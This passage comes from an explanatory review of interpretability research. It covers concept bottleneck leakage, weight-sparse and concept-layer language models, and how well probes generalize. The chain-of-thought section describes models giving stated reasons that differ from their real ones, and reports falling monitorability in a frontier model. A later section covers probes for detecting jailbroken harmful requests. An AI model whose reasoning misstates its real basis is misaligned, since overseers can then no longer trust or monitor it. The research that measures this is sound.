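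One way to detect leakage is to compare the model with a version of $\psi$ that receives the true concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that a jointly trained model made far fewer errors than this version. Predicted concept scores should not work better than the true concepts if they carry only information about those concepts, so $\psi$ must have received other information as well. Independently and sequentially trained models performed about as well as the version with the true concepts.

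Leakage can also occur without joint training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a model that predicted whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from its scores for two uninformative concepts, and did much better than chance. The paper explains that scores with many possible values preserve some of the image's structure even when they aren't trained to.

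In another test, researchers replace the concepts with nonsense. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that some recent CBMs exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, when the "concepts" were random strings or terms from Roman law. In these models, both the concept layer and $\psi$ were linear. If a pretrained network supplies activations $h$, the whole calculation is

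$$\hat{y} = W_\psi W_\phi h = W h,$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier. For example, suppose there are two activations and two concept scores, $c_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $c_2 = h_1 - h_2$. Then $\psi$ can recover $h_1$ as half the sum of the scores and $h_2$ as half their difference, whatever names the developer has given them.

Tapli and colleagues insert a nonlinear step into the concept layer, which keeps the two matrices from merging into one. This can't fully prevent leakage, because Koh and colleagues' $\phi$ was already a nonlinear network and its joint version still leaked.

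### What the remedies cost

Independent training prevents $\psi$ from learning a hidden code, but it requires concept labels and, in Koh and colleagues' bird test, produced four more errors per hundred photographs than joint training. Yes-or-no concept scores remove differences a code could use, such as that between 70% and 90%. Knab and colleagues report that such scores leak less but are harder to train and may be too rigid for subtle concepts. They can still carry a code, since eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own.

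A developer can also add a penalty for leakage to the training loss. According to *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), earlier methods typically either improved concept detection or reduced leakage, but lowered accuracy. The paper combines a leakage penalty with a more flexible $\psi$ and reports the best trade-off in its own experiments.

Some developers have added unnamed neurons beside the concepts, which recovers accuracy. Tapli and colleagues object that part of the decision then depends on neurons that people can't interpret.

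Limiting the number of concepts behind each decision is another common remedy. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, measure this with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For one image and one class, the contribution of concept $k$ is the size of its logit times its weight, $u_k = |\ell_k w_k|$. The program sorts the contributions from largest to smallest and finds the smallest number $m$ for which

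$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} u_{(k)} \ge 0.95 \sum_{k} u_k.$$

The NCC is the average of $m$ over all images and classes. If six concepts contribute 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4, the largest five cover 96% of the total, so $m$ is 5, although the sixth still has some influence.

The researchers tested this limit by replacing their concepts for the bird photographs with random words. The real concepts gave better accuracy at an NCC between 3 and 5, but the two were about equal at an NCC of 10 or more, so a reader of the longer explanations could not have relied on the concept names. Even under a strict limit, models with random words did far better than guessing.

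### Where the concepts come from

Labelling 112 attributes separately on each of 11,788 photographs would take about 1.3 million answers. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this:

- *Adding a bottleneck to a finished network.* A post-hoc CBM keeps a pretrained network and finds a direction in its activations for each concept. The developer supplies a few example images per concept, or just its name if the network is CLIP, which already links pictures to text.
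- *Asking a language model.* The label-free CBM (LF-CBM) gets a list of concepts for each class from a language model and uses CLIP to score images for them. The lists can include things no image could show. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" among the concepts for skin lesions.
- *Using an object detector.* VLG-CBM also starts from a language model's list, but a detector then looks for each concept in the images. The original version searched only images of the class for which the language model had proposed the concept, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the class. With random words, it came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network using only one or two concepts per prediction.
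- *Extracting concepts from activations.* A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds recurring features in a trained network, and a person or another model names them afterwards.

An SAE may not find the concepts a user wants. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 features on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs. It still lacked between 27% and 45% of the concepts in two lists related to ImageNet.

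Kulkarni and colleagues also scored each feature on how well it matched a named concept and on how reliably changing it steered the output of a connected model. Only 19% of the features were above average on both. This share is low partly because the cut-offs were averages, which only about 39% of features passed on the first score and 44% on the second. If the two scores were unrelated, 17% would have passed both, so the result suggests that a feature that matches a named concept well is hardly more likely than any other to steer the output reliably. They propose deleting the features with the lowest scores and training a small bottleneck for the user's missing concepts.

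### The method from MIT and Milan

De Santis and colleagues, who work at MIT and Politecnico di Milano, build a CBM from concepts that an ordinary classifier has already learned. Their method, Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on the classifier's activations and discard features that are almost never active.
2. For each remaining feature, show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and ask for a short name. Merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.
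3. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images.
4. Train a new concept layer on these labels, and then a sparse weighted sum that predicts the class.

They label images again instead of using the SAE's features directly as the bottleneck, because a feature's name is only a guess about what it responds to. The new layer therefore learns from images that GPT-4.1 has checked against the name. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet.

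The paper sets the NCC to 5, but this is an average over images and classes, and the concepts counted have to cover only 95% of the contributions. A particular prediction may therefore depend on more than five concepts, although VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site, reported that each uses at most five.

The next table compares accuracy at this setting, in percent. The VLG-CBM results are for a version that checks every image for every concept. This removes the leak through class labels, but would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor for ImageNet.

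| Test data | Ordinary network | M-CBM | VLG-CBM | LF-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 bird species) | 76.7 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 58.1 |
| ISIC 2018 (7 kinds of skin lesion) | 79.4 | 72.8 | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.2 | 72.2 | – | 62.2 |

M-CBM is less accurate than ordinary networks by three points on birds, four on ImageNet and almost seven on skin lesions, where accuracy probably matters most. The ordinary networks are ResNets, a design from 2015, so these figures show how much accuracy an older network loses when the bottleneck is added. The gap to the best current image classifiers is larger.

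M-CBM misclassified one of the skin images as basal cell carcinoma because its concept layer had activated "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. A dermatologist could make this correction, but Knab and colleagues point out that zero is ambiguous in many CBMs. It can mean that the concept is absent, that the evidence for it is weak, or that its presence is unknown.

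Some of M-CBM's concept names are also doubtful. Several concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 over-interpreted the highlighting that marked the relevant part of each image.

### Prototype networks

The prototype networks described earlier, which add up an image's weighted similarities to parts of training images, need no concept names. To calculate a similarity, the network divides the image into patches and compares the activations $h_j$ of each patch with the stored activations $p_k$ of prototype $k$. Only the closest patch counts:

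$$s_k(x) = \max_j\, \text{sim}(h_j, p_k).$$

The explanation shows the user the matching patches side by side.

A small example shows how Baniecki and Biecek could replace bird prototypes with car parts with little loss of accuracy. Suppose a network describes each patch only by its roundness and brightness. A bird's eye and a car's headlight might both score 0.9 for roundness and 0.8 for brightness, so they would match perfectly. Baniecki and Biecek's accuracy figures can't be compared with the table above because the underlying networks differ. Measuring how much the prototypes reduce accuracy would require a comparison with the same network trained without them.

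### B-cos networks

Ji and colleagues, in their survey of self-interpretable networks, place B-cos networks among the designs that multiply each input by a coefficient that itself depends on the input. In a B-cos network, a unit with a weight vector $w$ of length 1 computes

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; w \cdot x,$$

where $\cos(x, w)$ is 1 if the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 if it is at right angles to them. For $B > 1$, the unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. For any given image, the first factor is just a number, so each layer amounts to a matrix, and the layers multiply into one:

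$$f(x) = W_L(x) \cdots W_2(x)\, W_1(x)\, x = W(x)\, x.$$

The class score is then exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. A saliency map made from $W(x)$ is part of the network's computation, unlike the post-hoc maps that failed the sanity checks.

But the matrix changes with the image, so a pixel's contribution doesn't tell the doctor what would happen without that pixel. For example, if a single unit has $B = 2$, $w = (1, 0)$ and the input $(3, 4)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the output is $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$, all of it from the first number. If the second number is erased, the cosine rises to 1 and the output to 3. The map correctly described the sum, but it didn't show that the second number was lowering the output.

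A B-cos map also has no words in it, so it can highlight the shadow on an X-ray, but the doctor has to work out whether the network responded to the shadow's shape, brightness or position. Knab and colleagues write that fully interpretable designs commonly lose accuracy and are often impractical for images. They see CBMs as a compromise, in which people can read the reasoning from the concepts onwards but the network that finds the concepts remains complex.

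### The network that produces the concepts

De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that this network, $\phi$, is still a black box in every CBM, and that there is no systematic way to check whether it has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation. Accuracy on held-out concept labels is weak evidence that it has learned the intended concept. At the first hospital in the earlier example, the shadow and the scanner's mark agreed in 86% of cases, so a network that detected only the mark but labeled it "shadow" would get that concept right 86% of the time. At the second hospital, the two agree in only half of all cases, so the network's accuracy on that concept would be no better than chance.

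A doctor using a classifier that decides through human concepts can check "shadow on the lung" against the X-ray, whereas an ordinary classifier's prediction of "pneumonia" may take days to confirm. If she finds no shadow, she can correct the concept. But if she trusts the label without checking, it may mislead her more than a prediction alone would have.

A model can make that check easier by reporting where it found each concept. The model in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) divides an image into regions, scores the concepts in each one and adds up the regions' weighted scores to get the prediction. It reached 85.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which was the highest among the CBMs compared in the paper. A similar model for X-rays could show that its evidence for a shadow came from a corner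 of the image, outside the lung. However, three other pretrained networks select and outline the regions, and the doctor can't interpret those either.

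## Can language models be trained to be interpretable?

A concept bottleneck model for identifying birds needs about a hundred named attributes. A language model of this kind would need named concepts for almost anything people write about. Language models also make a separate prediction for every token, so even a short answer can take hundreds of predictions, and nobody can read the activations that produce them.

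Three recent designs use training to make part of this computation readable, instead of explaining it afterwards. Weight-sparse transformers have so few connections that people can trace some of them one by one. The ParityTransformer forces its activations through a set of sparse features in every layer. Steerling-8B adds a layer of named concepts just before the output. The designs that make more of the network readable also cost more to train.

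### Weight-sparse transformers

A neuron in an ordinary transformer often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has activations by letting the features overlap. For example, three features can share two activations if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Neither activation then belongs to a single feature, and when one feature has a strength of 1, the readings for the other two each change by −0.5.

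In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage superposition by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero. Weights are the parameters that multiply activations, so each nonzero weight connects two parts of the network. With few connections, a network has less room to spread one concept across many neurons.

Researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

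They then wrote 20 simple tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could do it. Their algorithm removed as many nodes (neurons and other single activations) as it could by fixing each one at its average value. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token ($e^{-0.15}$).

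When sparse models and dense models (ordinary models with nearly all their weights in use) predicted Python code equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. The sparse models also depended on their circuits, and did much worse at a task when the researchers disabled only the nodes in the circuit for that task.

### Two circuits

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. If a string opens with a single quotation mark, it works as follows:

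1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, one of the units that carry out attention, uses the first neuron to weight the earlier tokens. It copies the second neuron's value from the tokens with the most weight.
3. The copied value is negative, which raises the probability of a single closing mark.

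The attention head computes

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $s_j$ is a score for token $j$ based on the first neuron, and $v_j$ is the second neuron's value there. Suppose there are ten tokens. The opening mark has a score of 5 and a value of −1, and both numbers are 0 for the other nine. The mark then gets $148/157$ of the weight, or 94%, and the output is −0.94. A double mark would give +0.94.

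A second circuit chooses between one closing bracket for a simple list and two for a list inside another list. It marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The table applies this rule to invented examples, with a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
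| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. A developer who tested only on lists of ordinary length would have missed this failure under distribution shift, but Gao and colleagues could predict it because the circuit was readable.

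These were favourable cases, because the researchers chose circuits that looked simple. Each one took about a day to interpret, and only some nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data. The six channels at the centre of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would be hard to find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### The cost of sparsity

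Making a model sparser gives it smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers conclude that it would be infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

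They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other type. A similar test on colons and line breaks had a smaller effect. Here the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation, which raises Rudin's question of whether a second model matches the first.

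### Explanations of single weights

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight is used for. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 small programs, each a guess about which tokens the weight matters for. One program might pick out words such as "called" and "shouted".

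To test a program $f$, the researchers restored the weight only at the tokens that $f$ picks out and measured the loss $L_f$. With $L_0$ for the loss of the intact model and $L_{\varnothing}$ for the loss with the weight removed everywhere, they calculated

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}.$$

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only at the tokens the program picks out reduces that rise to 0.0002, the recovery is 80%. The researchers also measured the recovery from restoring the weight only at the other tokens, which should be small if the description is good. They called a weight interpretable if the recovery was at least 75% at the chosen tokens and at most 25% at the others. The program could pick out no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise a program that picked every token would pass.

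The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, the researchers scored each description on ten more samples of text and counted only weights that passed reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Reliably, on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
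| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. On the strictest measure, sparsity raised the share of interpretable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that most affected predictions passed. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. A description that passes covers only when a weight matters, and someone still has to work out what the weight contributes in those cases.

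### The ParityTransformer

A sparse autoencoder fitted after training may find features that the network itself does not use. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, address this by putting sparse features inside the network. Each transformer layer contains a block that processes every token's activations separately. In the ParityTransformer, the activations that enter this block must first pass through a bottleneck, which rewrites them as

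$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i \phi_i.$$

Here $S$ is the small set of features active for the token, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its direction. The block receives only $\hat{x}$, so it can't use information that the active features leave out.

The difficulty is storing the dictionary. A million features with 2,048 numbers each would take about two billion numbers per layer, more than all the parameters of the largest ParityTransformer. Mack and colleagues instead compute each feature's direction from its index, written in binary. For each coordinate of the direction, they count the ones in a fixed selection of the binary digits. The coordinate is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. Feature 6, for example, is 110 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first and second digits has a count of two and is positive, while one that uses the first and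 third has a count of one and is negative.

This sounds arbitrary, and it is. The researchers' hypothesis is that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will produce interpretable features, because training adapts the rest of the network to them. They prove that two directions of length 1 with $d$ coordinates overlap by at most

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d},$$

which is about 0.045 for $d = 2048$. In the example of three features sharing two activations, the overlap was 0.5.

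Checking every feature for every token would also be slow, so the program arranges the features in a hierarchy. It keeps the strongest top-level features and then checks only the features directly below them.

Mack and colleagues trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The larger ParityTransformers needed 20 billion tokens of text to reach the loss that a comparable dense model reached with 3 billion. The researchers estimate that training, including the bottlenecks' computation, takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability.

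With that extra training, the main 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the dense model on all four language measures. A second version, trained with additional losses meant to make its features more selective and easier to interpret, did worse than the dense model on three of the four. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 26.4%, compared with 29.3% for the dense model. Making features easier to interpret may therefore also reduce performance in ways that the main version's results don't show.

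The researchers report that their features match or beat those of a sparse autoencoder fitted to a dense model on several measures, including how well changing a feature steers the output. But the features have no names after training, so a person or another model still has to guess what each one means. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually have unrelated meanings, so each needs its own name. The weights that process the features are also dense, so a reader can see which features are active but can't follow the computation between them as she could in the quotation-mark circuit.

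### Named concepts in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an AI company, chose the names before training. In August 2026 it presented Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company first had to label its training text with concepts:

1. A language model gave short tags to 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags.
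2. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, used a language model to name the others and merged near-duplicates, which left a library of more than 33,000 concepts.
3. The company trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts, and that model labelled about 11 billion passages.

People generally found the names sensible. In a blind test on 34 concepts, eight people rated how well names fitted the words most typical of each concept. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The labels on individual passages were less accurate. A language model rated the predicted concepts' relevance to new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5. Guide Labs counted a rating of 2, "minimally present", as a success.

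The concept layer sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output. It splits the activations $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Each named concept $i$ has a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned direction $K_i$. The second sum carries information that the library doesn't cover, using about three times as many features as there are named concepts. These features are unnamed. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums leave out.

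The model computes the logit of a possible token $y$ by multiplying $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$. Because this step is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

Suppose the text so far is "The pneumonia cleared up after a course of" and the token in question is "antibiotics". The numbers below are invented.

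| Part | Strength | Effect at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial infection | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Hospital treatment | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cooking | 0.2 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| Unnamed feature A | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Unnamed feature B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 7.5 |

If the logit of "rest" is 5.0, "antibiotics" is about 12 times as likely as "rest" ($e^{2.5}$). Removing "bacterial infection" from the sum lowers the logit of "antibiotics" to 3.9. If that concept contributes nothing to "rest", "antibiotics" becomes a third as likely as "rest". A user can calculate this effect from the table without running the model again.

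The parts always add up to $h$ because the remainder is defined as $h$ minus the two sums, so the exact split is no evidence that the names are right. If someone replaced the direction for "cooking" with random numbers, the remainder would change to compensate and the total would still be 7.5. Tapli and colleagues' image models were accurate with random strings as concepts for a similar reason. Whether Steerling-8B's contributions mean anything depends on its training.

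Guide Labs added three losses to the usual text-prediction loss. The first trains the named concepts to match the labels. The second trains the unnamed features to reproduce what the correct named concepts leave out. The third penalises the unnamed features for duplicating the named concepts. Training also drops the remainder at random so that the model relies on it less.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs at first fed the correct labels into the concept layer instead of the model's own estimates. It reduced the share of correct labels from 100% to 50% during the main training run, then to zero in a shorter second stage. From then on, training the model to reduce its text-prediction errors could again cause its estimates to carry hidden information.

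The design covers only the last step, so the network that estimates the concepts is still a black box, as in the image models. Guide Labs acknowledges that its guarantee applies to specified questions about an output, not to every part of the network.

### How much passes through the named concepts?

Guide Labs measures how much of each prediction the concept layer explains. It adds the sizes of the named and unnamed parts and divides by the total size of all three. In the example, the named concepts contribute 4.0 in total, the unnamed features 3.0 and the remainder 0.5, which gives

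$$\frac{4.0 + 3.0}{4.0 + 3.0 + 0.5} = 93\%.$$

The named concepts alone account for 53%. If they had contributed 0.5 and the unnamed features 6.5, the measure would still be 93%, although a reader could understand only 7% of the prediction.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a value of 87.6% for Steerling-8B after the second stage of training. That figure doesn't show whether the named concepts' share is large or small. The design allows up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed features for each token, and none of the losses directly rewards a larger named share. Guide Labs also tested a version without the remainder, which scored 100% by construction, but its predictions were so much worse that the company kept the remainder.

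A language model also rated how well each concept's name fitted the tokens the concept promotes most, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Training did not directly require this match, so it is some evidence that the names describe what the concepts do.

Steering gives a more practical test. If the model uses the "bacterial infection" direction for that idea, then adding the direction to its activations should make it write about infections. This worked poorly after the main training run. The text became less fluent, and some of the rarer concepts never switched on, however strongly the researchers added them. The company attributes both problems to the fact that training did not include such additions. The model already relied on the concept directions, but the additions to its earlier layers put it out of distribution.

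Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering. Its score, which combines fluency with the presence of the concept on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 1.02 to 1.15. Naming the concept in the prompt instead of steering had scored 1.16 on the earlier version.

Steerling-8B also allows a different way of measuring which input words mattered. Most language models generate text from left to right, but this one fills in blocks of masked tokens and is trained with tokens masked at random. A user can therefore mask a word and measure the effect while keeping the input similar to the training data, which LIME and SHAP often can't do. However, the company's own method, integrated gradients, also evaluates blends of a word and the mask, which never appear in training.

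### Performance and scaling

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on 150 billion more in the second stage. The company reports that the model scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The six other models averaged 57.8% and ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%.

The gap was larger after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average for five other models.

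These are a company's results on its own model. The company took the other models' scores mainly from published reports, whose test conditions may have differed. The comparison also can't show how much the concept layer lowers the model's scores, because the models differ in compute, training text and design.

Guide Labs measured this overhead by training small models with and without the concept layer, over a roughly thousandfold range of compute. It concluded that the layer adds a small overhead that does not grow with scale. The layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and 4% of Steerling-8B. The company expects it to be below 1% in a frontier model. This estimate assumes the concept library stays the same size, but a more capable model might need more concepts.

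In the small models, all four of the company's interpretability measures improved with compute. For instance, the concepts matched the labels more closely, and a larger share of each prediction passed through the concept layer. Extrapolating from compute alone gave a share of 91.5% for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 87.6%.

In the final third of the full training run, the named and unnamed parts also began to carry much more of the same information, a problem that had not appeared in the small tests. Changes in the second stage reduced this overlap by 19%. Developers of a larger model couldn't rely on the trend alone to rule out similar surprises.

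### Distance from frontier models

The three designs are all small by current standards.

| Design | Largest scale reached | What people can read | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Individual connections, in simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times as much compute |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion parameters | Active features in each layer, once someone names them | 8 to 14 times as much training compute |
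| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Named concepts in the last step | A small, fixed amount |

Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models as capable as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as Steerling-8B. They also hope to look in frontier models for the kinds of circuit they find in these interpretable models. Another suggestion is to train a sparse model to match a frontier model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would need less compute than explaining the whole model, but it would again produce a separate explanation that someone has to check.

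Larger models may also do things that can't be described briefly. The quotation-mark circuit is readable partly because its task is simple. A circuit for diagnosing pneumonia from a patient's notes could have thousands of connections, too many for a doctor to read.

### Written reasoning

Many frontier models write out a series of steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This needs no special network design, and anyone can read the result. A model might write, "The X-ray shows a shadow on the right lung, and the patient has a fever, so pneumonia is likely." A doctor can follow this far more easily than a list of 32 concepts.

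But the model computes that sentence from the same unreadable activations as its diagnosis. Ordinary training rewards plausible text and correct answers, and neither requires the stated reason to be the real one. A model that relied on the scanner's mark might still mention the shadow, because medical texts usually explain pneumonia in terms of shadows and hardly ever in terms of scanners. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that a model can write a sound argument for an answer it reached in an entirely different way.

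Written reasoning can still affect the answer, since the model takes its own earlier tokens as input. In a long multiplication, for example, the final digits may depend on intermediate results that the model has written down. The text is therefore likely to be more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem than when it could have answered without it.

A developer can test one step of the model's reasoning by changing it, for example by replacing "shows a shadow" with "shows no shadow", and letting the model continue from there. If the diagnosis stays the same, it probably did not depend on that sentence. If it changes, the sentence mattered, but the scanner's mark may have too. The test can show that a stated reason had no effect, but it can't reveal a reason the model left out.

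A concept layer could help reveal such omissions. If a model wrote about the shadow but a concept such as "medical imaging equipment" contributed most to its answer, the doctor would have reason to be suspicious. This would work only if the library contained a suitable concept and the relevant information passed through that concept rather than through the unnamed features.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability, the degree to which observers can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Developers who read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour therefore can't assume that it will stay as informative in the next model.

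## Do interpretations stay accurate when the data shift?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and concept predictors are fitted to data, as are the models they describe. When the data change, both the model's answers and the explanation of how it reached them can become wrong.

Suppose the developer trains a probe at the first hospital to detect from a network's activations whether an X-ray shows a shadow. The shadow and the scanner's mark usually appear together there, so the probe may partly respond to the mark. At the second hospital, the network might still use the shadow to diagnose most patients correctly while the probe is wrong about whether the network detected one. The probe can also be accurate when the diagnosis is wrong.

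### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, would give interpretations that stay accurate when the data shift. A probe limited to a few of these features is less able to exploit accidental patterns in its training data than a probe on thousands of raw activations.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested this with probes that detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, while others had an added instruction that made the prompt harmless, such as asking only how many words the request contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and instructions absent from training.

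An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse, although training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped. Probes that combined five or more features were almost as accurate as the linear probe, but their accuracy fell more on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The SAE's imperfect copy of the activations was part of the cause, since a linear probe on the copy also did slightly worse than one on the original.

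The SAEs did help to expose a shortcut in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless training data contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the comparison. The linear probe might have generalised worse if the SAEs had not exposed the shortcut.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed the conclusion. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, so the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He thought a fairer test of interpretability would let people read the features and decide which ones the probe may use. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that an ideal SAE should have won the comparison, but they still thought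 a tool meant to find a model's concepts should have done better on a concept as important as harmful intent.

### A concept that worked only in English

One detection task is limited evidence for judging SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, also mostly with Gemma 2 9B. The tests included very small training sets, unequal class sizes, wrong labels and covariate shift.

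For small training sets and unequal classes, a practitioner who picks the best method on validation data would, on average, gain nothing from having SAE probes as an extra option. With wrong labels, validation data can't be trusted to pick a method, so the test compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better.

The covariate shift experiment used eight tasks with altered test data. Some prompts were translated into another language, and in others cartoon characters replaced historical figures. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally performed better on the altered data than the sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes.

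The most informative failure involved a feature that a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms". Used alone to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", the feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

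The description was accurate for English sentences. A reader who relied on it for a French sentence about a living room would conclude that the model had not detected the living room, but the model may well have represented the idea with other features.

Kantamneni and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that the probes had included irrelevant features. They used another language model to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, then kept only the most relevant. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for a test of logical entailment, much less than the shift had lowered it. The gain was small because the feature whose description fit the task had itself stopped working.

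Reading the SAE features exposed shortcuts here too. In a task of telling human text from ChatGPT text, one feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. The researchers later found the same shortcut by checking which words most strongly activated an ordinary probe, so an SAE was not essential to find it.

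Results are less favourable to linear probes when the task is to detect answerability, which is whether the supplied material contains an answer to a question. Heindrich and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) that both SAE features and linear probes on raw activations transferred well to some datasets and badly to others. A developer therefore can't assume that a linear probe will generalise just because it beat an SAE in other tests.

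### Why long inputs defeated Gemini's probes

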